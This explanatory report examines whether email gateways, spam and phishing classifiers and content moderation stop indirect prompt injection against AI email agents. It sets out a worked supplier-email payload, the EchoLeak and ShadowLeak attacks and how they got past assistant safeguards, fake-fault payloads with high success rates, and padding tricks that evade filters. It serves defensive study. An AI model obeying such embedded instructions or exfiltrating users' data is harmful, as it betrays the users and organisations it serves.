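# Do spam filters and content moderation stop prompt injection?

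## What prompt injection is and what existing filters look for

Prompt injection is text that an AI model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when someone other than the user planted the text in material the model processes on the user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The text that carries the instruction is called the payload. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a third party mounts an indirect attack, and that in many cases the victim is the model's user.

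Prompt injection is most dangerous with agents, AI systems that read content and use tools to do things such as send mail or open pages. NIST describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for example, by calling a function) and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent that obeys a payload can therefore use whatever permissions its user has granted to carry it out.

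Payloads reach agents through email providers, social platforms, shops, journals and app stores, which already filter for spam, phishing, malware and abuse. If those filters also stop injected instructions, an attack that works in a laboratory, where researchers give the payload directly to the agent, may be much harder in practice.

### An ordinary email with one extra paragraph

A packaging supplier might email a customer's purchasing manager about a late delivery. Three paragraphs give the new dates and revised prices, and a fourth asks the reader's AI assistant to forward the thread to an address outside both companies. The manager skims the first lines and asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. If the assistant follows the instruction in the fourth paragraph, it sends the price negotiations to a stranger. NIST lists a nearly identical case, in which an attacker prompts a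 model inside an email client to forward certain messages to an inbox the attacker controls.

A person who read that far would find the request odd and probably ignore it. Models are less dependable here, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent it by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such division between instructions and data. They receive the user's request and the supplier's email as one run of text, from which they predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but these measures add a distinction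 that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Researchers have demonstrated the attack on commercial products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a case in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send internal data to an attacker. The user did not have to click anything.

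### Where the filters stand

An email gateway sits between the supplier's outbox and the manager's assistant and inspects mail before it reaches the mailbox. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists the checks in Microsoft 365 in order. A reputation check judges a sender, domain, IP address or link regardless of the message text. Microsoft checks the sender's reputation first and rejects most spam at this point. It then scans the message and its attachments for malware. Next, it applies any rules that the customer's administrators have written, such as one that notifies a manager about mail from a particular sender. Content filtering comes last. It sorts suspect messages into bulk mail, spam and phishing, marks the clearest spam and phishing as "high confidence", and identifies spoofing, where a sender poses as someone else.

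An older guide to Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's paid email protection, describes what these stages examine. The service checks whether the sending server is authorized to send for its domain, and whether a name or address imitates someone the recipient knows. It opens attachments in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a malicious file can do no damage. Machine learning models then analyze the header, body and links, and other heuristics examine the body's structure and word frequency. The service inspects the words of the fourth paragraph only in this late stage.

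Some checks continue after delivery. Microsoft can remove a message from mailboxes if it later judges it to be spam, phishing or malware, and it tests links again when someone clicks them. Meanwhile, Microsoft's search system indexes the text, which makes it available to Copilot, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains. An agent that handles mail as it arrives may act on a message before Microsoft removes it, and the second link test doesn't run if the agent never clicks a link.

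The supplier's request could also appear in a comment on a public page. The writer first needs an account, which the platform may check for signs of automation or past abuse. Automated moderation may examine the comment before or after it appears, and readers can report it. An agent sent to read the page reads the comment along with everything else. Kale and Vishwanath cite a message in a public issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that made an agent publish data from its user's private repositories. They also cite a message in a public Slack channel that led Slack's AI to leak content from private channels.

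Submitted documents are a third route for prompt injection. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview. An upload form may check the file type and scan for malware. The organisation may then check that the application is complete, or, if it is a journal, compare the manuscript with published work. In the recruiter's system, the model does part of the screening, so the hidden line may reach it before any person opens the file.

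The three families of filter differ in their targets and in the evidence they use:

| Filter family | Abuse it targets | What it inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Email gateways | Spam, phishing, spoofed senders, malware | Sending server and domain, attachments, links, wording |
| Platform moderation | Spam, scams, harassment, banned content | Account and posting history, links, wording and images, user reports |
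| Screening of submissions | Malware, fraud, copied work, entries that break the rules | File type and contents, the submitter's identity, overlap with earlier texts |

### What a verdict does to the agent

An email filter can handle a message in five ways. It can refuse the message at the gateway, so that it never enters the customer's systems, or quarantine it in a holding area outside the mailbox. Microsoft always quarantines high confidence phishing, and by default only administrators can open those messages. The filter can also send the message to the junk folder, deliver it with a warning, or deliver it normally. Platforms and submission systems have roughly equivalent options. For example, a site can block a comment, hold it for review, or leave it up with reduced visibility.

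Refusal and quarantine keep the text away from both the person and the agent, unless somebody releases the message. Junk folders and warning banners protect people by changing their behavior, since recipients seldom open the junk folder and a banner makes them more careful. Whether an agent sees a junk message depends on what its connection to the mailbox returns. Google's *Method* page on listing Gmail messages documents a setting that lets a program include spam and trash. The equivalent request in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, returns messages from the whole mailbox, including deleted items. The agent may not receive a warning banner, and if it does, the banner is one more piece of text for the model to weigh against the payload.

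Evidence on how assistants treat junk mail is limited. In 2024, mike_lenart_ma asked on Microsoft's user forum, *Does CoPilot 365 read "blocked" emails, spam, etc.?* Another user, Bipin-prakash, tried it and reported that Copilot could summarise an item in the junk folder but could not draft a reply until the item was moved elsewhere. One informal trial from February 2024 is weak evidence of how Copilot behaves today. Still, a model has to read a message to summarise it, and reading it is enough to expose the model to any payload it contains.

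Labels for confidential material have the same weakness. According to Microsoft, a sensitivity label keeps an email's content out of Copilot's answers if an administrator has written a policy to that effect, and such policies cover only emails sent since the start of 2025. Knutsson (2026) reported in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that since late January a fault had let Copilot's chat feature summarise emails marked confidential, despite policies meant to prevent it.

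Some providers now enforce a filter's verdict on the agent. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a Gmail connector for AI agents that withholds spam and suspicious mail. The agent cannot recover a withheld thread by broadening the search or fetching the message directly. Microsoft has gone further in one respect, with a rule that hides all external email from Copilot but leaves it in the person's inbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) found that the rule, in public preview since July, also applies to old messages. The rule would stop the attack in the fourth paragraph of the supplier's email, but it would also leave the manager's assistant without any supplier's emails about deliveries. Administrators may therefore prefer to apply it only to likely targets such as executives.

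### Incidental barriers and injection detectors

When Google's connector withholds a thread, it gives a reason. The possible reasons include "spam", "suspicious sender", "suspicious content" and "prompt injection suspected". The first three come from incidental barriers, which are filters built to stop other kinds of abuse but which may also stop a payload. The last comes from an injection detector, a rule or model built specifically to recognise payloads. Security vendors have been adding these detectors to email and content security since 2024.

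This difference affects what it means to claim that email security "blocks prompt injection". If a gateway refuses the supplier's message because its domain has a record of spam, the fourth paragraph didn't affect the decision, and the same paragraph from a clean domain would get past that check. A detector that recognises the paragraph itself should work whoever sends it. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. For example, when Microsoft's new detector finds a payload in an email, Defender treats the message as high confidence phishing and quarantines it, as it would a fake bank notice.

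### Measuring a filter

Three figures describe how well a filter performs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming emails contain payloads. A filter flags 8 of those 10, along with 20 of the 990 harmless emails.

- Recall is the share of real payloads that the filter catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 20 of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are payloads: 8 of 28, or about 29%.

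Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the same filter screens 100,000 emails containing the same 10 payloads, its recall and false positive rate don't change, but it now flags about 2,000 harmless messages along with 8 payloads, and precision falls to roughly 0.4%. A reviewer would open about 250 harmless messages for each real attack. Kale and Vishwanath make the general point that harmless traffic outnumbers attacks so heavily that a detector is usable only if its false positive rate is very low.

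Commercial mail filters work to much stricter limits than the one in the example. Microsoft's service targets are to catch more than 99% of spam with fewer than one false positive in 250,000 messages. The example's 2% rate is about 5,000 times higher. The 99% target measures recall for spam only, so a filter could meet it and still miss almost all prompt injection payloads.

### What is left to notice

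An injection needs no link, malware, insult, sales pitch or special file format. Microsoft points out in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that even a plain text file can hold one. An attacker may hide the text from human readers, for example in white type on a white background, but the supplier's fourth paragraph is in plain view and could still work.

Those checks would find little to flag in that email. Its domain belongs to a real company that has written to this customer for years, and the message came from that company's servers. It contains no attachments or links. It reads like ordinary business correspondence, in which people ask each other to forward things every day. A list of forbidden phrases would catch only clumsy attempts, and David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

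Whether the paragraph is an attack depends partly on what the user asked the agent to do, which the email doesn't show. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what its user requested. By that definition, a note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a meeting is harmless, although it reads much like a payload. Even detectors built to catch injections confuse the two. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state) trained in the usual way and found that they flagged a median of 90% of such harmless instructions in applications included in their training data.

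*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, 2026) adds a check for conflict between the user's request and the instructions in a retrieved email. A gateway cannot make that comparison because it handles the supplier's message before the manager has asked the assistant for anything. It can examine only the message and its sender, and a polite paragraph from a known supplier gives a spam or phishing filter little to detect.

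## Sender, link and attachment checks in email

Before an email gateway analyzes a message's wording, it checks the sender's identity and past record, the links and any attachments. These checks stop much ordinary abuse, but the supplier's email about the late delivery would pass nearly all of them.

### Sender authentication

An email sender can put any address in the From line, so receiving servers use three standards to check whether the address is forged.

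Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner uses the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains, to publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server takes the domain from the return path, the address for bounced mail, and checks whether the sending server's IP address is on that domain's list. The check returns a pass, a fail or one of several inconclusive results.

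With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the domain publishes. A pass means that a server holding the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

A fraudster could still pass SPF and DKIM for one domain while showing the recipient another in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes that gap. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, the domain in the From line must align with the domain used for either SPF or DKIM. Accepting either match helps with forwarded mail, which often fails SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the list, but keeps a valid DKIM signature if nobody has changed the text. The domain's owner can also publish a preference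 for how receivers should treat mail that fails, such as quarantine or rejection. Under the current standard, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), receivers can consider that preference but make the decision themselves.

The supplier's email passes all three checks even if an attacker took over a salesperson's mailbox and added the fourth paragraph there. The message still leaves from a listed server with a valid signature and the right From line. The DKIM signature covers the fourth paragraph too, but it shows only that the paragraph did not change in transit.

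An attacker without access to the supplier's accounts can register a domain and set up SPF and DKIM for it. These standards verify which domain sent a message but don't check whether its owner is honest. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter describes a fraud campaign on June 1 that worked this way. The attacker posed as company executives and asked some recipients for reports on unpaid customer invoices and others to redirect a salary to a new bank account. All the messages came from a Slovak domain through Amazon's bulk mail service, passed SPF and met the matching requirement through DKIM. The executives' names appeared only in the display name, which is free text beside the address that DMARC doesn't check. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment because the fraud depended on victims replying. They closely resemble the supplier's email, except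 that their target was human.

Administrators can set overrides that let mail from chosen senders skip part of the filtering. They might do this for a long-standing supplier, or after a filter has held up an important order. Microsoft's third-quarter *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that malicious messages spoofing familiar business services exposed the risks of such overrides.

### Reputation and sending volume

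A reputation check looks up the record of earlier mail from the sending IP address and domain. Depending on that record, a mail provider may accept a message, delay it, move it to the junk folder or refuse it. Google shows senders some of what it records through dashboards, which include quality ratings for their IP addresses and domains and the percentage of their messages that recipients mark as spam. Google tells senders to keep that percentage below 0.30%.

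The packaging supplier's customers have little reason to report its delivery notices as spam, and a manager who stops reading before the fourth paragraph won't report what it contains. An attacker who takes over the supplier's mailbox therefore inherits its clean record. A newly registered lookalike domain is less useful to an attacker because it has no history, and the gateway may detect that its name imitates a known contact. Reputation probably hinders injection mail more than any other check in this group, but mainly when the attacker lacks an established account.

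Providers also track how much mail each sender sends. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets stricter rules for anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, avoid unsolicited messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google has been stepping up enforcement since November 2025, including temporary and permanent rejections. An attacker who sends one email to one purchasing manager is far below the 5,000-message threshold.

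Even a large campaign can look small to each of its targets. The June fraud reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours, but fewer than two people per organisation on average. A provider that handles mail for thousands of organisations can spot such a burst, while a gateway that serves one company would receive only one or two odd messages. The June messages also shared traces of the script that generated them, which investigators could use to connect them, but a single injected email offers no such pattern.

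### Links

An email filter compares the web addresses in a message with lists of known malicious sites. It may also follow redirects or load the page to look for a fake sign-in form. It can then allow the link, block it, or rewrite it so that another check runs when someone clicks.

Most of the email attacks that Microsoft detects contain a link or file that this check can examine. Microsoft found that 78% of email threats in the first quarter of 2026 relied on links. Malicious payloads (Microsoft's term, mostly for harmful files) made up 19% of attacks in January and 13% in both February and March. Many of those files also lead to a web page. In March, 94% of them were used to steal passwords, either by linking to a phishing page or by showing a fake sign-in screen on the victim's device.

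The 78% figure covers only threats that Microsoft detected, so it partly reflects what the company's filters are good at finding. Undetected attacks may well rely on links less often.

Phishers rely on links, so they disguise them rather than drop them. Some put the web address in a QR code, which a scanner that reads only text will miss. Microsoft counted 18.7 million QR code attacks in March. Others put a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, in front of the fake page to delay automated scanners. A better scanner can still find the link in both cases.

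The supplier's email contains no links, but its fourth paragraph includes an email address. A gateway that looked up the address's domain might recognise a malicious one. The lookup would reveal much less if the address were at a popular free webmail service.

The established email threat closest to prompt injection is business email compromise, which Microsoft defines as a text-based attack. The attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts and tries to obtain a payment or sensitive documents. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter, against 8.3 billion phishing threats, or roughly one for every 780. More than 80% of first messages were generic, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk, and the fraudulent request came later. The victim and the filters therefore have several messages to judge, whereas an injected instruction can work in one.

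### Attachments

The attachment scanner identifies the file's type, compares the file with known malware and may open it in a sandbox to observe its behavior. It then labels the file clean, malicious or unscannable. The supplier's email has no attachment, so there is nothing to scan.

Moving the fourth paragraph into an attached price list would change little. In the sandbox, the document would only open and display text, and the harm would begin later, when the assistant reads that text.

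According to *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (Addison, 2026), written for the security company Darktrace, most email security looks for signs that a sender is trying to engage the reader. An injection email only has to reach the inbox and stay there without attracting attention. Darktrace sells a product meant to fill this gap.

### Phishing with an instruction added

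Some injection emails are conventional phishing emails that also target an AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on one such campaign, which the email security company Barracuda described in October 2026. The email gave the reader a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware, and included the password in the body. It also contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the reader ignored the email, the assistant might later describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary and so send the reader back to it.

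Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, covers the same campaign for the security company Malwarebytes. The article relies on Barracuda's research, so it isn't independent evidence, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz adds that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how a tool extracts and prepares the email.

An email like this has all the usual signs of phishing for filters to detect. The theft still depends on someone opening the attachment, so a gateway that removes the file prevents the theft even if the assistant follows the instruction. Filters can do very well against such mail. In one campaign that used invisible characters, Microsoft's other layers flagged over 99% of the messages.

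Barracuda's sample was harder to catch than most. Its From and To lines showed the same mailbox, which made it look like internal correspondence. Its public-sector domain and trusted spam confidence score (the mail system's rating of a message) helped it pass reputation filtering. Its file was locked with a password, and scanners often cannot open locked files. A gateway could treat any email that contains both a locked file and its password as suspicious, although some businesses send harmless files that way.

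Another of Barracuda's examples is closer to the supplier's email. An invoice message contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, which was to change a vendor's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary could wire money to the attacker. This fraud doesn't need a malicious page or file, so the check on the sender's record may be the only one of these checks that could detect it.

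### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Two demonstrations from 2025 succeeded against widely used products, using emails that contained instructions for an AI assistant but no phishing lure for the human reader.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak mentioned earlier came from a flaw that researchers at Aim Security named EchoLeak. The attacker's email read like ordinary business correspondence. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and follow the email's instructions. It then put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

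Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists the safeguards that the attack got past, all of them part of Copilot: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, a browser rule on where images could come from, and Copilot's citation of the emails it used. Ravia says little about the mail filters in front of the inbox. According to Ravia, an attacker could write from any address, and the team knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. That claim is broad enough to cover mail filter settings, but Ravia reports no test of them.

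In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) say that the victim's organisation probably has spam filters and other standard email security. They assume that the attacker's message gets through because it is only text and has no malware attached, but they did not measure whether it does.

Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, before Aim Security published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

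ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material and writes reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and then open a URL with those details added. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company had no network traffic to inspect.

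Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) stresses that the attack involved no attachment to test in a sandbox and no click by the user. The email did contain a web address that Gmail's link checks could have examined, but Radware, the security company that found the flaw, doesn't say whether they did or whether Gmail raised any warning. The longer technical version of the report describes how OpenAI's safeguards blocked the first direct attempts, later versions worked some of the time, and the final version succeeded in every repeated test. That 100% success rate measures how often the agent obeyed an email already in the mailbox.

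Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on September 3, about two weeks before Radware announced it.

Both emails needed a web address because of what the assistants could do. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, so the data had to leave through a link or an image. The assistant in the supplier example can forward a thread, so the attacker only needs to include an email address. Giving an agent more tools can therefore let an attacker write an email with less for link checks to inspect. Link checks can also miss an attack that does use a web address. The final version of EchoLeak sent its request through a Microsoft Teams service, so a check on the address might have found only a trusted domain.

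Radware lists calendar invitations with hidden instructions as another route for the same attack. Microsoft notes in its second-quarter report that mail systems handle invitations differently from other attachments, and that an invitation can put a malicious link into a calendar without the user opening anything. The number of malicious invitations nearly quadrupled in June, although they remained a small share of harmful files. The malicious invitations Microsoft describes carry links meant for people, but an agent that reads the calendar would also read any text in them.

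Published demonstrations are a biased sample of attempts, because researchers can only show an assistant obeying an email that reached it. If a filter quarantines the first version, they can change the sender or wording and try again, and their report will describe the version that worked. Radware describes its failures against the agent in four phases but mentions no failed delivery. Every message may have arrived, or Radware may not have thought the lost ones worth recording. Neither Ravia nor Radware gives the age or history of the sending domain, which could have greatly affected a reputation check.

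How often reputation and link checks stop an injected email is an open question. Real attacks can't yet answer it, since Addison wrote in May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak show only that the checks sometimes fail. Barracuda said in its July 2025 *Threat Spotlight* that older gateways, SPF, DKIM and standard IP blocklists are no longer enough against email aimed at AI assistants, but it offers no delivery tests in support and recommends the kind of product it sells. It is right about SPF and DKIM, which were never meant to judge the instructions in a message.

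## Spam and phishing classifiers that read the text

An email that passes the checks on its sender, links and attachments still has to get past a text classifier, a model that labels a message based on its wording. The attack in the supplier's email is entirely in its wording, so a classifier seems to have the best chance of catching it. The label a classifier assigns depends on the examples it learned from, which is easiest to see in naive Bayes, an early, simple spam classifier.

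### How naive Bayes scores an email

A naive Bayes classifier learns from mail that people have labelled as spam or ordinary. For each word, it divides the share of spam messages that contain it by the share of ordinary messages that do. If "verify" appears in 6% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail, its likelihood ratio is 6. A word that is rarer in spam than in ordinary mail has a ratio below 1.

To judge a new message, the classifier starts with the odds that any incoming message is spam (the prior odds) and multiplies them by each word's ratio. It then divides the result by itself plus one to get a probability, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4/5, or 80%.

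Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are even (1 to 1). With invented ratios for four words in each message, the calculation looks like this:

| Email | Words and ratios | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | "verify" 6, "account" 3, "suspended" 12, "immediately" 5 | 6 × 3 × 12 × 5 = 1,080 to 1 | 1,080 / 1,081, or 99.9% |
| Supplier's email | "forward" 0.8, "thread" 0.5, "delivery" 0.3, "prices" 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 to 1 | 0.108 / 1.108, or about 10% |

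"Forward" and "thread" come from the fourth paragraph, and in this example they lower the estimate, which would be 21% without them. Even if "forward" had a ratio of 6, the same as "verify", the estimate would be only 45%. The classifier also ignores word order and meaning, so it can't detect that the thread would go to a stranger.

The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. Words such as "account" and "suspended" often appear together, so the classifier counts some evidence twice, and its probabilities tend to be too close to 0% or 100%. It can still classify most messages correctly.

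Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a filter of this kind that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones. It estimated the probability that an email was spam from the fifteen words that most strongly indicated either spam or ordinary mail, and treated anything above 90% as spam. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no ordinary ones.

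Graham argued that filters should read the text because spammers can get around any other barrier but always have to deliver their message. Most spam is a sales pitch in a narrow vocabulary. A spammer who rewrote the pitch to resemble the recipient's ordinary mail would sell much less.

Prompt injection weakens this argument. The fourth paragraph has to persuade a model rather than excite a customer, so it may use wording that spammers never use. Graham also recommended training each filter on its user's own mail, so that words typical of that person's correspondence count in a message's favor. For the purchasing manager, those words would include the names of packaging materials, which a supplier's email is likely to mention.

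### What neural classifiers change

Newer classifiers are mostly neural networks, which use word order and context. They can learn that "special offers" is more suspicious than "this approach offers", a distinction Graham hoped to capture by counting pairs of words. They can also handle disguised text better. 9to5Google reported that Google developed RETVec to help Gmail's classifiers deal with lookalike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing.

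Neural classifiers still learn from labelled spam and phishing. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a large language model that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam. Google credits this model alone with blocking 20% more spam than before. That training doesn't specifically prepare the model to flag a polite request to forward a thread, unless the training data also includes labelled injection emails, which some vendors have begun to add.

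Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Neither this figure nor Microsoft's 99% target for spam covers injected instructions.

A general-purpose language model could do better, because it can detect that the fourth paragraph asks an assistant to send business correspondence to an outsider. But its answer would also depend on how it is prompted. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that asks the model to label each email as either phishing or safe. The supplier's email doesn't ask for a password or a payment, so a model could interpret it correctly and still reasonably label it "safe".

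### Four classifiers and 120 injection emails

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, revised 2026) provides the most direct test of text classifiers on injection emails. It introduces an attack on email agents in which the message describes a nonexistent fault in the mail system and presents the attacker's goal as the repair.

Across 480 trials with six language models, the false fault reports succeeded 353 times (73.54%), while four standard templates that told the agent to follow the attacker's instruction succeeded in only 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. An injected email may therefore need to persuade the model after all, and the supplier's fourth paragraph, which contains only a request, might often fail against a recent model. If persuasive payloads had a recognisable vocabulary, a text classifier could learn to catch them, much as Graham's filter caught sales pitches.

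Wu and colleagues tested whether existing spam and phishing classifiers stop prompt injection. Their 120 emails covered four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing from the victim's account, giving the user false information, and deleting mail or cluttering the mailbox. For each goal, they used five payloads with each of six models.

They ran these emails through four classifiers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open AI models. They chose the most downloaded ones that accept email text, excluding those that handle only SMS messages or web addresses. The most popular had more than 3.3 million downloads.

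| Classifier, by publisher | Built to detect | Emails flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| cybersectony | Phishing | 9 of 120 (7.50%) | 4.00% to 13.64% |
| ealvaradob | Phishing | 8 of 120 (6.67%) | 3.42% to 12.61% |
| h-e-l-l-o | Spam | 6 of 120 (5.00%) | 2.31% to 10.48% |
| mrm8488 | Spam | 11 of 120 (9.17%) | 5.20% to 15.67% |

Each classifier missed more than 90% of the attacks. Running all four together would help only if they flagged different emails. With no overlap, they would have caught 34 of the 120, or 28%.

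The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking of the classifiers may be due to chance. The intervals also apply only to this style of email, because one model wrote all the payloads to the same general plan. A different style could produce higher or lower rates.

One possible explanation, suggested by Wu and colleagues, is that spam classifiers mainly detect patterns such as requests for credentials and suspicious web addresses, while these payloads address an AI agent and differ from the text the classifiers were trained on. The mrm8488 classifier's results are consistent with this. On its own test set it had a recall of 98.7% and a precision of 98.5%, according to Hugging Face's *BERT-Tiny fine-tuned on Enron Spam Detection*. Its training data combines spam, such as adverts for medicines, with ordinary mail from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. An email about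 delivery dates and prices would probably resemble the Enron mail.

The explanation is untested because Wu and colleagues didn't run ordinary phishing through the same classifiers. The classifiers may do badly on any email from the mid-2020s, especially a classifier trained on mail more than twenty years old. The explanation would be much stronger if they caught most of the ordinary phishing from that period but missed the injection emails.

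The test set also contained no harmless emails, so it can't be used to measure false positive rates. A classifier that flags 7% of injection emails is not distinguishing them from real notices from mail systems if it flags 7% of those too. The mrm8488 classifier's published scores imply a false positive rate of about 1.5% on its own test data. It flagged 9.17% of the injection emails, well above that rate, so it may have picked up a weak signal, perhaps because phishers also send fake notices about mailbox problems. But its false positive rate on real technical notices could be higher than 1.5%.

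### Gmail, Outlook and commercial gateways

The four classifiers are open models that judge text alone. A commercial gateway also checks senders and links, and its developer can train it on far more mail, so it might catch more than 5% to 9% of these emails. But commercial filters also have to keep false positives extremely rare, which makes them less able to act on weak evidence when the text resembles ordinary business mail.

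In another part of their study, Wu and colleagues sent injection emails to real applications connected to ten live mail services, including Gmail and Outlook, with GPT-5.2 as the model. They hijacked all 492 compatible combinations of application and service, in an average of 1.89 attempts. At least some injection emails therefore reached the agent through every service, but the study didn't count how many the services blocked or sent to spam.

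Their Gmail results allow a rough estimate of how much the filters stopped. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the easiest model to hijack, they hijacked 63 applications in 89 attempts. If each attempt was one email, at least 71% of the emails reached the agent, so Gmail's filters stopped at most 29%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, hijacking the same 63 applications took 151 attempts. The filters had no information about which model would read each message, so most of the extra failures presumably came from the model.

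Even the 71% may overstate how well an attacker would do, because the researchers controlled both the sending and receiving accounts. Some agents may also have read the spam folder, in which case a filter could have flagged a message without stopping the attack.

Evidence on commercial gateways is thinner. In one demonstration, Immersive's *Weaponizing LLMs* (2025) found that the Mimecast gateway blocked a plain link or marked it as spam but delivered an email that carried only text instructions for an AI assistant. This is consistent with gateways depending heavily on links, but it doesn't show how often they deliver such emails.

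A laboratory test by the security company Forcepoint has the same limitation. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney sent an email with hidden instructions to a test mailbox at Microsoft, where it arrived and displayed normally in Outlook. A summariser that Gibney had built without safeguards then gave false information in all ten runs. Gibney didn't set out to measure filtering, and all ten runs processed the same email, so the sample for judging the mail filter is one delivered message.

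Larger collections of injection emails exist, but researchers have used them to test other defenses. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), for example, comes from a public challenge that tested such emails against injection detectors in a simulated mailbox with no spam filter.

Researchers have already tested real mail providers against another kind of attack, email spoofing. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) sent forged emails to 35 mail services and recorded whether each email reached the inbox, went to the spam folder or never arrived. At 33 of the services, at least one forged email reached the inbox. The researchers sent only 12 emails to each service, partly to keep earlier messages from affecting how later ones were treated.

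No one appears to have published an equivalent test of injection text on Gmail, Outlook or a commercial gateway. A useful test would send the supplier's email with and without the fourth paragraph, from accounts with similar histories. Any difference in delivery would show the paragraph's effect.

### Dilution with harmless text

One common way spammers attack text classifiers is to add harmless words. The phishing email in the worked example had odds of 1,080 to 1 of being spam. Adding ten harmless words with a ratio of 0.5 each would divide those odds by 1,024, lowering the probability of spam to about 51% even though all the threatening words are still there.

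This can happen by accident. Graham describes a spam message that got through his filter because it contained the names of programming languages he often wrote about and a friend's surname. It would probably not have passed another person's filter.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews earlier studies of attempts to get spam past filters. In one, Lowd and Meek found that adding a fairly small number of words could get about half of the blocked spam through a filter. In another, small changes to individual characters cut a neural classifier's accuracy on Enron mail from 99% to 40%. Hotoğlu and colleagues also attacked six neural filters themselves, with changes that ranged from single characters to whole paragraphs written by AI.

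Attackers use such tricks on real filters. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that used invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. Microsoft's other layers of defence mostly caught the campaign.

The sender of the supplier's email has less need for any of this. Spammers add harmless text because their own message contains suspicious words. The fourth paragraph contains few, and it already follows three paragraphs of real business. One defense in the review by Hotoğlu and colleagues divides each email into segments, so that harmless passages can't hide a suspicious one. In the worked example, the filter would then score "forward" and "thread" on their own, giving odds of 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance of spam. That is higher than 10% but still far below a typical threshold.

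Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, describe two recent phishing emails padded with harmless text. One was a fake demand to renew cloud storage that contained hidden terms and conditions from an Adidas newsletter. The attacker had apparently copied a newsletter that filters were known to accept. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and hid a passage from an online romance novel, perhaps so that a filter would mistake it for a writer's subscription email.

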